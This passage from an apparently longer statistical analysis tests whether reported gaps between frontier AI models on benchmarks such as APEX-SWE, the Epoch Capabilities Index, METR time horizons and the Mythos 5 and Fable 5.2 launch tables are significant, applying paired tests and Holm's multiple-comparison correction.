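Five of the six pairs have overlapping intervals, but two of those five differ significantly. All the models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test would further lower the threshold for significance. If the correlation between models' scores were 0.5, the threshold would be about 4 points, and Gemini's lead over Fable 5 would also be significant.

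Some readers instead check whether one model's score lies outside the other's interval, but this test is too lenient. If both intervals are equally long, a score exactly on the edge of the other model's interval gives an unpaired p-value of 0.17.

### Fable 5's lead on APEX-SWE

On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. The next four models were Opus 4.8 (45.3% ± 6.3), GPT-5.3 Codex (41.5% ± 6.3), Opus 4.7 (41.3% ± 6.3) and GPT-5.5 (40.8% ± 6.5).

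Fable 5's 20.2-point lead over Opus 4.8 exceeds sampling noise whether the unlabelled ± means a 95% interval or one standard error. If the bars are 95% intervals, as they seem to be on APEX-Agents, the lead is 4.5 standard errors. If they show one standard error, the lead is 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02).

The other four models can't be distinguished using these figures. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 4.5 points, which gives a p-value of 0.33 if their results are independent. The lead would be significant only if the results had a correlation of at least 0.75. The four scores span 4.5 points, while four equally good models would typically span about 6.7 points if their results were independent and 4.7 points if the correlation were 0.5.

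Scores on parts of the test are less certain than the total. Mercor points out that Fable 5 is the only model that did better on debugging tasks (69.7%) than on tasks that involve connecting systems (61.3%). The overall score is halfway between the two, which suggests that each category has half the tasks. If so, each category score has an interval of about ± 8.8 points, and the 8.4-point difference between them has a p-value of 0.18. Fable 5's 26-point lead in debugging is much better established than the claim that debugging is its stronger category.

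### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

An index combines several benchmarks into one number. If the index is a weighted average and the benchmarks share no tasks, its standard error follows from those of the parts:

SE(index)² = w₁² × SE₁² + w₂² × SE₂² + …

where each w is a benchmark's weight. Averaging cancels some of the noise, but a small test with a large weight can still make the index less precise than its best component.

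Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, and prints no interval beside it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, with a score of about 62, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's 57.

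Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and task counts of the nine tests in its index, which is enough to estimate the missing interval. The standard errors in the table are upper limits, calculated for a score of 50% with the task as the sampling unit.

| Test | Weight | Tasks | Trials per task | Largest standard error | Share of the index's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 | 1.8 points | 3% |
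| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | 2.0 | below 1% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | 5.0 | 3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | 4.4 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | 6.2 | 16% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | 6.0 | 33% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | 7.9 | 26% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 1% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1% |

The figure for AA-Briefcase is rougher than the others. Its score is an Elo rating, and the gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one side wins. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. An error of 5.2 points in a win rate near 50% corresponds to about 36 Elo points, or 1.8 points on a 100-point scale after this conversion.

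Together these figures give the index a standard error of at most 1.6 points, which is lower than for most of the nine tests but higher than for AA-Omniscience. The tests have 5,156 tasks in total, but the index is only about as precise as a single test of 1,000 tasks, because four coding and science tests with a combined 308 tasks carry half the weight and produce 92% of the variance.

Fable 5.2 leads by about 3 points. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the lead has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, which gives a p-value of 0.17. If the variance splits evenly between tasks and trials, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the p-value to 0.09. The lead would then be significant if the two models' results had a correlation above 0.27, which is likely. But Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, and if the gap before rounding were 2 points, the correlation would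 have to be 0.68. Fable 5.2 is probably ahead on tasks like these.

These intervals don't account for the choice of benchmarks, which can matter as much as sampling noise. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version of the index and tied with it at 53 on the current one, according to the French site Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026). Some of that 5-point change may be sampling noise, since the gap on each version is subject to it. But the current version also measures a different mix of skills, and an interval calculated within a single version would not show the effect of that difference.

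Artificial Analysis uses intervals for some of its separate tests. When Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the model's lead over Claude Opus 5 on one test of office work as "within the confidence interval." It also called the two models effectively tied on AA-Briefcase, where their ratings were 1,694 and 1,685.

It also publishes 95% intervals for AA-3D, in which people judge interactive 3D scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives intervals of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 67-point gap between them is well above the 38 points needed for significance. A week later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 1,318, and its 47-point lead over Fable 5.2 is also significant if Astra's interval is about as wide.

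GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 47 Elo points on AA-3D means it would win about 57% of head-to-head comparisons. But AA-3D has only 55 tasks, and if the intervals reflect only variation in the judges' votes, they omit the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In the extreme case where all votes on a given task go to the same model, Astra would win about 31 tasks and lose 24, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.42).

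### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis runs every model on the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also covers models that have taken different ones. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(C − D)) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the models and benchmarks that overlap, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. A model needs at least four benchmark results. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

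A nearly saturated benchmark gives an imprecise estimate of C. With n tasks, the standard error of the C implied by one benchmark is 1 / (a√(np(1 − p))), where p is the model's score. This is 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%, even though the standard error of the score is smaller. Adding harder benchmarks can therefore make the index more precise than adding tasks to nearly saturated ones would.

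Epoch AI publishes a table of scores with lower and upper bounds, but it doesn't label their confidence level. These values are from a version that includes models released up to June 2026:

| Model | ECI | Interval | Distance below | Distance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
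| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that gap is 4.9 points if the bounds are 90% intervals and 4.1 points if they are 95% intervals. The p-value is about 0.95 in both cases. The lead would still be far from significant if the errors partly cancelled and the standard error were a tenth as large.

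Much of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores may well cancel when two similar models are compared. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, yet its interval is nine points wide. It would have no width if Epoch AI had reset the scale each time it re-estimated the scores. The upper part of the intervals also grows steadily with the score, which suggests that the whole scale stretches from one re-estimate to the next and raises the scores of all the strong models together.

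Readers who treat the intervals as independent will therefore miss some real differences. GPT-5.4 came out seven months after GPT-5 and scores 6.2 points higher, but the unpaired p-value for that gap is between 0.07 and 0.13. Epoch AI has since changed its method. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. In a Bayesian model, every simulated draw contains a score for each model, and the probability that one model is better than another is the share of draws in which it scores higher. Because the comparison is made within each draw, variation that affects both scores equally cancels out.

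The choice of benchmarks in the index also affects the ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Epoch AI scales both versions of the index to the same level, so GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead overall can be compared with its 3-point deficit on software engineering.

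Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and mentions that the six include the two highest on the ECI, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably the other one. Fable 5.2's record is 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's earlier 166, which is a large gap for this index, but the two scores may come from different fits, so the difference is only approximate.

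### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)) )

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

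METR's intervals account for more sources of noise than most, covering both tasks and trials and allowing for related tasks. The benchmark has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026). To build an interval, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and each time refits the curve used to estimate the model's time horizon. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so an estimated horizon of 12 hours could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 24.

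The overlap rule also applies here, but to ratios. Two such intervals stop overlapping when one model's time horizon is four times the other's, but the difference is already significant at a ratio of about 2.7 (2 to the power of 1.41). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a ratio of 2.7 would equal about 7 ECI points.

METR resamples separately for each model, so its intervals don't show how much noise two models share. But it publishes the raw data, so anyone could draw the same task families for both models in each resample and calculate an interval for the ratio of their time horizons. That interval would probably be much narrower than one calculated from the two separate intervals.

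Some uncertainty remains outside the intervals because it comes from the way METR fits the curve or measures human time:

| Source | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 each way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves | No |
| Errors in human task times | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | No |

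The shape of the fitted curve can lower a model's estimated horizon even when its results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which stretched it towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve fell more steeply.

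Human times contain errors because few people, or none, attempted each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest times are likely to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, and this lengthens the strongest models' time horizons most. The errors shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so they affect the number of hours more than the ranking.

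METR finds that reasonable changes to its method generally leave the results inside the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. For example, Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7 when the public part of the test is removed, mainly because that part includes a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model did well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

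The tasks provide less information about models' limits as models improve, because none is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Such a model fails few long tasks, so the interval for the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends heavily on the assumed curve. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

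## The June 2026 comparison table for Claude Mythos 5, line by line

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and described Fable 5 in its launch post as state of the art on nearly all tested benchmarks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic, that the new model outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on all benchmarks. In the system card's summary table, Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.5 on every line where both have a score. On the six best-known lines, five of the leads are significant when tested individually, and four remain significant after a correction for six tests.

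### The six lines and their task counts

Two of the lines are SWE-bench Pro, with 731 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. The other four come from three benchmarks.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions, some with images. Developers report two scores, one for the model alone and one with tools such as web search and code execution. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the open web. In OSWorld-Verified, the model operates an Ubuntu computer by mouse and keyboard to edit documents, browse the web or manage files, and a script checks the result.

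Anthropic reports that HLE has 2,500 questions. In the version with tools, it blocks websites known to discuss the exam, and a Claude model reviews the transcripts for answers taken from such pages. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong and keeps them in the total, so the denominator is still 2,500. For BrowseComp, one of Anthropic's charts covers "the full set of 1266 BrowseComp problems", and Anthropic mentions no omissions in the card.

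Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks, but eight of them need Google Drive and often fail to start because of network problems. The maintainers of OSWorld-Verified accept results on either 369 or 361 tasks and ask evaluators to state which they used. Anthropic used 361. OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks or trials for GPT-5.5 on any of these lines.

The table uses the usual counts. It assumes one trial per task and treats the two scores as independent.

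| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, no tools | 2,500 | 59.0% | 41.4% | 17.6 points | 1.4 points | 12.6 | below 0.001 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 80.3% | 58.6% | 21.7 | 2.3 | 9.3 | below 0.001 |
| HLE, with tools | 2,500 | 64.5% | 52.2% | 12.3 | 1.4 | 8.9 | below 0.001 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 88.0% | 84.4% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.0085 |
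| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 85.0% | 78.7% | 6.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 88.0% | 83.4% | 4.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The two BrowseComp scores have standard errors of 0.91 and 1.02 points, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.91² + 1.02²), or 1.37 points. This gap is the smallest of the six, but the evidence for it is stronger than for the larger gaps on OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench because BrowseComp has many more questions.

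Anthropic seems to use the same formula elsewhere in the card. For DeepSearchQA, a search test with 900 prompts, it prints a ± beside the scores of three Claude models. Mythos 5 answered 87.0% of the prompts fully correctly, with a printed margin of ±2.2 points, and the formula gives the same margin: 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 900) = 2.2 points. The margins for the other shares of answers in that table match the formula to within about a tenth of a point. Anthropic could therefore easily have printed such intervals for its own scores in the comparison with rivals.

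### Why six tests need a stricter standard

If two models are equally good, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one false alarm. Someone who picks out the significant leads in a launch table therefore has a much higher than 5% chance of picking a false one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. BrowseComp's p-value of 0.0085 is just above that, so only three leads would pass.

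Holm's procedure gives the same protection and is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that lead and all later ones are not counted as statistically significant.

| Step | Benchmark | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HLE, no tools | below 0.001 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | passes |
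| 2 | SWE-bench Pro | below 0.001 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | passes |
| 3 | HLE, with tools | below 0.001 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | passes |
| 4 | BrowseComp | 0.0085 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | passes |
| 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 0.028 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | fails |
| 6 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.38 | not reached | fails |

The thresholds can rise while the chance of any false claim stays at or below 5%. Suppose the models are equal on three of the six benchmarks. Until Holm's procedure makes its first false claim, all three are still in the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. This holds even when the tests aren't independent, as with the two HLE lines, which use the same questions.

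OSWorld-Verified misses its threshold very narrowly. Mythos 5's lead amounts to 22.7 tasks out of 361, and about 23.1 would have been enough.

A company that wants a model to operate computers, and decided before seeing the table to look only at OSWorld-Verified, is making one test and can use the p-value of 0.028 without correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a looser correction that limits the expected share of false leads among those it accepts, rather than the chance of accepting any. Its threshold for the fifth-smallest of six p-values is 5/6 × 0.05, or 0.042, so it would accept the lead on OSWorld-Verified. Holm's procedure suits a claim that Mythos 5 is ahead on every benchmark in a list, since one false entry makes the claim false.

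No correction can account for benchmarks that a developer leaves out of the summary table. According to the card's text, Fable 5 came second to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on Finance Agent, a test of financial research that isn't in the table. That result also contradicts the statement that the new model was ahead on all benchmarks.

### Many models on one test

The number of comparisons grows even faster when several models take the same test, because every pair is a comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, August 2026) first simulates four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of 2,000 repetitions, at least one of the six pairs showed a false significant difference. This is less than the 26% expected from six independent comparisons because the pairs overlap, so a model that is lucky against one rival tends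 to look lucky against the others too. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4%.

The paper then uses real answers from six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Mandujano Reyes chose models with similar scores, from 23.8% to 29.1%, so that their order was in doubt. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, whether or not the test paired the answers by question. Only three did after Holm's or Bonferroni's correction.

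All three differences that survived the correction are between models at least three places apart in the ranking. None of the five gaps between neighbours was significant even before the correction, and the smallest p-value was 0.22. The top model was clearly better than the fifth and sixth, but not statistically distinguishable from the second, third or fourth.

The significance of one of the three surviving differences depends on the method. In a regression model that accounts for both the subject and the question, that difference's p-value was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. OSWorld-Verified is similar, since two reasonable procedures give different results for it.

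Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether all the models are equal, and comparing pairs only if that test is significant. For the six models, this test gave a p-value of 0.0005 when answers were matched by question and 0.013 without matching.

The experiment used weak models on one multiple-choice test, so the share of rankings that survive won't carry over to Mythos 5. But the experiment's published standard errors imply correlations of about 0.26 to 0.50 between pairs of models' results, somewhat lower than in *Legal Research Bench*. The highest is between Yi-6B and its chat version.

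### How the count changes with other assumptions

The significance of the three largest leads doesn't depend on the exact denominators. Both HLE leads would pass Holm's strictest threshold even if the developers had scored only a tenth of the questions. Clustering the SWE-bench Pro tasks by repository raises that benchmark's p-value to 0.001, which still passes.

Differences in grading and in how the developers guard against copied answers are unlikely to overturn the HLE result either. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use blocklists for the version with tools, but their lists may differ, and Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. To erase the lead with tools, these differences would have to account for more than 200 of the 2,500 answers.

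The BrowseComp lead is less secure. It is about 46 questions, and if five of Mythos 5's correct answers were invalid, the p-value would rise to 0.02 and the lead would no longer pass Holm's test. Anthropic describes no check for copied answers on BrowseComp like the one it ran on HLE. The lead would also fail the test if the developers had scored fewer than about 1,050 questions, although nothing suggests that they did.

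For OSWorld-Verified, the result could depend on how many tasks OpenAI used, which is unknown. A score of 78.7% is possible in a single run on 361 tasks (284 passes) but not on 369, which suggests OpenAI used the smaller set. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's 75.0% for GPT-5.4 isn't possible in a single run on either set. If OpenAI averages several runs, 78.7% could also come from 369 tasks.

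If OpenAI did use all 369 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed about 290 of them. If it passed all eight Google Drive tasks, it scored 78.2% on the 361 shared tasks, and Mythos 5's 6.8-point lead is significant under Holm's test. If it failed all eight, perhaps because they didn't start properly, it scored 80.4% on those tasks, and the lead shrinks to 4.6 points, with a p-value of 0.10.

The first table ignores Anthropic's five runs, which makes the standard error somewhat too large. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the maintainers' official results, lists Agent S3 as averaging 62.6% over ten runs with GPT-5 and 66.0% over five runs with Claude Opus 4.5. The standard deviations between runs were 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively. The binomial standard error is about 2.5 points in both cases, so variation between attempts at the same task made up roughly a third of the variance with GPT-5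 and a fifth with Claude Opus 4.5.

If the same shares hold for Mythos 5, averaging five runs lowers the p-value on OSWorld-Verified to about 0.02, even if GPT-5.5 had only one run. The lead then passes Holm's test, as it would with a share of 10%. But if tasks that use the same application tend to succeed or fail together, and this raises the variance by more than 4% to 10%, the lead no longer passes.

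A paired comparison would make a larger difference. The next table applies the lowest, median and highest correlations from *Legal Research Bench*. For Terminal-Bench, the paired p-values also account for the five trials per task.

| Assumption | BrowseComp | OSWorld-Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Leads that pass Holm's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial per task, unpaired | 0.0085 | 0.028 | 0.38 | 4 of 6 |
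| OpenAI ran 369 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.5 passed the extra eight | 0.0085 | 0.018 | 0.38 | 5 of 6 |
| OpenAI ran 369 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.5 failed the extra eight | 0.0085 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 4 of 6 |
| Five OSWorld runs for Mythos 5 | 0.0085 | about 0.02 | 0.38 | 5 of 6 |
| Only 1,000 BrowseComp questions | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.38 | 3 of 6 |
| Paired, correlation 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 5 of 6 |
| Paired, correlation 0.45 | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 5 of 6 |
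| Paired, correlation 0.56 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 6 of 6 |

OSWorld-Verified passes if the correlation between the two models' results is at least 0.04, which is far below any value in either study. It therefore failed in the first count mostly because the per-task data are missing, unless OpenAI used a different set of tasks. Terminal-Bench is the only line still in real doubt after pairing.

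In Anthropic's own 2024 paper, Miller recommended that reports comparing models include the score differences, their paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. Adding three columns for them to the launch table would have settled most of these cases.

Outsiders can already roughly estimate the noise in gaps on OSWorld-Verified, because its maintainers publish the full record of every run they verify. According to Yutori, these include a run in which Fable 5 scored 86.0%, close to the 85.0% that Anthropic reports for both of its models. Anyone could calculate how strongly Fable 5's results correlate with those of another verified model. Wang found that on most benchmarks the total noise in a gap is highly predictable across pairs of models, so even a different pair would give a reasonable estimate of the noise in the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5.

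### Six more lines in the system card

R&D World compared the two models on these six lines. The summary table has six more lines with scores for both, and Mythos 5 leads on all of those too.

Two of these benchmarks have published task counts. On CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, Mythos 5 scored 28.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.1%. The 1.5-point gap has a standard error of at most 7.6 points and a p-value of 0.84. On ArxivMath, a set of 71 problems taken from recent mathematics papers, the scores were 78.5% and 71.5%. The 7-point gap has a standard error of at most 7.2 points and a p-value of 0.33.

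Adding these two lines gives eight tests. The same four leads pass, but BrowseComp passes only narrowly because its threshold falls to 0.05/5 = 0.01. The p-value for OSWorld-Verified now has to be below 0.0125, and it misses by more than before. OSWorld-Verified would still pass in a paired comparison at any of the three correlations.

The other four lines are two GraphWalks long-context tests and two HealthBench medical tests. They give partial credit, and the card lists no task counts for them. Mythos 5 leads on them by 6.2 to 17.4 points. If the count included these four lines, BrowseComp would keep its place only if all four had smaller p-values than BrowseComp does.

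### GPT-5.5 Pro and teams of agents

Anthropic's table compares Mythos 5 with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI also sells a stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, and reports its scores for three of the table's six lines. Mythos 5 is clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on HLE, by 15.9 points without tools and 7.3 points with them. But on BrowseComp, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, 2.1 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro's 90.1% (p = 0.09).

Anthropic also tested a stronger configuration, in which a lead copy of Mythos 5 could hand out parts of the work to other copies. It scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, 3.2 points above GPT-5.5 Pro (p = 0.003), though this score is probably slightly too high because it was the best of several team arrangements that Anthropic tried. Using a team raised Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points, more than the single agent's 3.6-point lead over GPT-5.5. That lead is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the search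 tools and token budgets rather than from the models. Anthropic allowed a single agent up to 10 million tokens per question, and OpenAI doesn't give a limit for GPT-5.5.

### The same count for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score on all six lines. The next table compares it with Mythos 5 using the same task counts, again with one trial per task and no pairing, and lists the leads in the order Holm's procedure tests them.

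| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mythos 5's lead | Standard error | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.2% | 26.1 points | 2.4 points | below 0.001 | 0.0083 |
| HLE, no tools | 44.4% | 14.6 | 1.4 | below 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| HLE, with tools | 51.4% | 13.1 | 1.4 | below 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 76.2% | 8.8 | 2.9 | 0.003 | 0.0167 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.7% | 17.3 | 5.9 | 0.004 | 0.0250 |
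| BrowseComp | 85.9% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six leads are significant, and the same five pass Holm's test. The Terminal-Bench lead is significant this time, because 17 points is a large enough gap even for 89 tasks. Anthropic took Gemini's highest score from the public leaderboard, which if anything understates the gap. Gemini ran in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, and Anthropic had no score for Gemini in mini-SWE-agent, so the harness may explain part of the difference.

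On BrowseComp, Mythos 5's lead is significant over GPT-5.5 but also loses significance in an unpaired comparison with Gemini, which scored 1.5 points higher than GPT-5.5. In a paired comparison, the lead over Gemini would be significant if the correlation between the two models' per-question scores were above 0.36, which is near the bottom of the range in *Legal Research Bench*.

On OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic also lists Google's newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 78.4%. Mythos 5 leads Gemini 3.5 Flash by 6.6 points, with a p-value of 0.021. Using that p-value would move OSWorld-Verified behind Terminal-Bench to fifth place in the list, where it would still pass because the threshold is 0.0250.

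Claiming that Mythos 5 beats both rivals involves 12 tests, so Holm's procedure should start at 0.05/12. Nine of the 12 leads pass, the same nine as when the two rivals are counted separately. The three that fail are OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench against GPT-5.5, and BrowseComp against Gemini.

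## The November 2026 comparison table for Claude Fable 5.2, line by line

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with different safeguards. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) counts 15 lines in the launch table and finds one of the two new models ahead on 13. Three of those 13 lines have no score from another developer. In the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, 12 lines include a score from another developer's model, either a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the new models beat the best of these scores on 11.

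Two of those 11 leads are statistically significant given the published task counts, and two more are so large that they almost certainly are too. Whether most of the others are significant depends on how strongly the models' results correlate, or on unpublished numbers.

### Lines with a task count

Anthropic's launch table gives no task counts. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 gives them for four of the lines, and Artificial Analysis's list of the tests in its index gives them for FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Briefcase. The counts below are correct if the tests didn't change between those documents and the launch.

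The column "tasks needed" shows how many tasks would make the published gap just significant in an unpaired comparison with one trial per task:

n = 3.84 × ( p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B)) ) / gap²

For FrontierCode 2.0, this is 3.84 × (0.250 + 0.245) / 0.063², or about 480. An evaluator would need about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

| Line | New Claude model | Best outside rival | Lead | Tasks | Tasks needed | p-value |
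|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 57.2% | 17.0 points | 2,500 | 60 | below 0.001 |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo | 1,785 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,611 | 174 Elo | 91 | 30 | below 0.001 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | 6.3 points | 132 | 480 | 0.30 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | 6.5 | 70 | 370 | 0.39 |
| AA-Briefcase, rubric | 66.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 61.8% | 4.3 | 91 | 960 | 0.55 |
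| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | 4.4 | 34 | 870 | 0.70 |
| Chartography, no tools | 73.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 72.5% | 0.9 | 100 | 18,700 | 0.89 |

The top two leads are significant even without per-task results, and would also pass Holm's correction. The Elo calculation uses the earlier upper limit of 36 points for the standard error of one rating, which gives the gap a standard error of 51. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5's 15-point lead over Fable 5.2 on this line, one of the two exceptions in Franzen's count, has a p-value of 0.77 and could easily be chance.

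The other five p-values are upper limits, because most of these scores average several trials and three of the five tests give partial credit.

Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether an agent's change to real open-source software is good enough to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the scoring of the previous version, which had 150 tasks. Each project's maintainers write a weighted list of criteria covering behaviour, style and conventions. A change earns points on these criteria but gets zero if it fails any marked as a blocker. The benchmark score averages five attempts per task. Cognition also reports a pass rate.

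Artificial Analysis runs three trials on each of the 132 tasks. If both models were tested this way, and half the variance comes from tasks and half from trials, Fable 5.2's lead would be significant if the correlation between the two models' single-trial scores were above 0.39. With a correlation of 0.45, the median in *Legal Research Bench*, the p-value would be 0.03.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks and concludes that its scores are "the most accurate ranking currently available". But even a perfectly graded test with 132 tasks could rank two closely matched models in the wrong order.

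Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research. In September, Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for three Claude models, each averaged over at least ten trials per task, and said that a given model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 6.0 points for Fable 5.1's score of 52.6%. Averaging ten trials would reduce that to 4.5 only if about half the variance were within tasks, as in Wang's U-shaped curve. If Fable 5.2 also had ten trials and GPT-6 Astra had three, as on the public leaderboard, the lead would be significant at a correlation above about 0.42. That threshold is just below the median correlation of 0.45, so this lead is as uncertain as the one on FrontierCode. Neither lead would remain significant after Holm's correction for a dozen lines.

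The rubric line of AA-Briefcase is harder to judge because nobody has published how much scores vary from task to task. The lead would be significant if the per-task differences between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon had a standard deviation below about 21 points. That is possible, since each task's score averages many criteria.

### FrontierSWE and its 34 tasks

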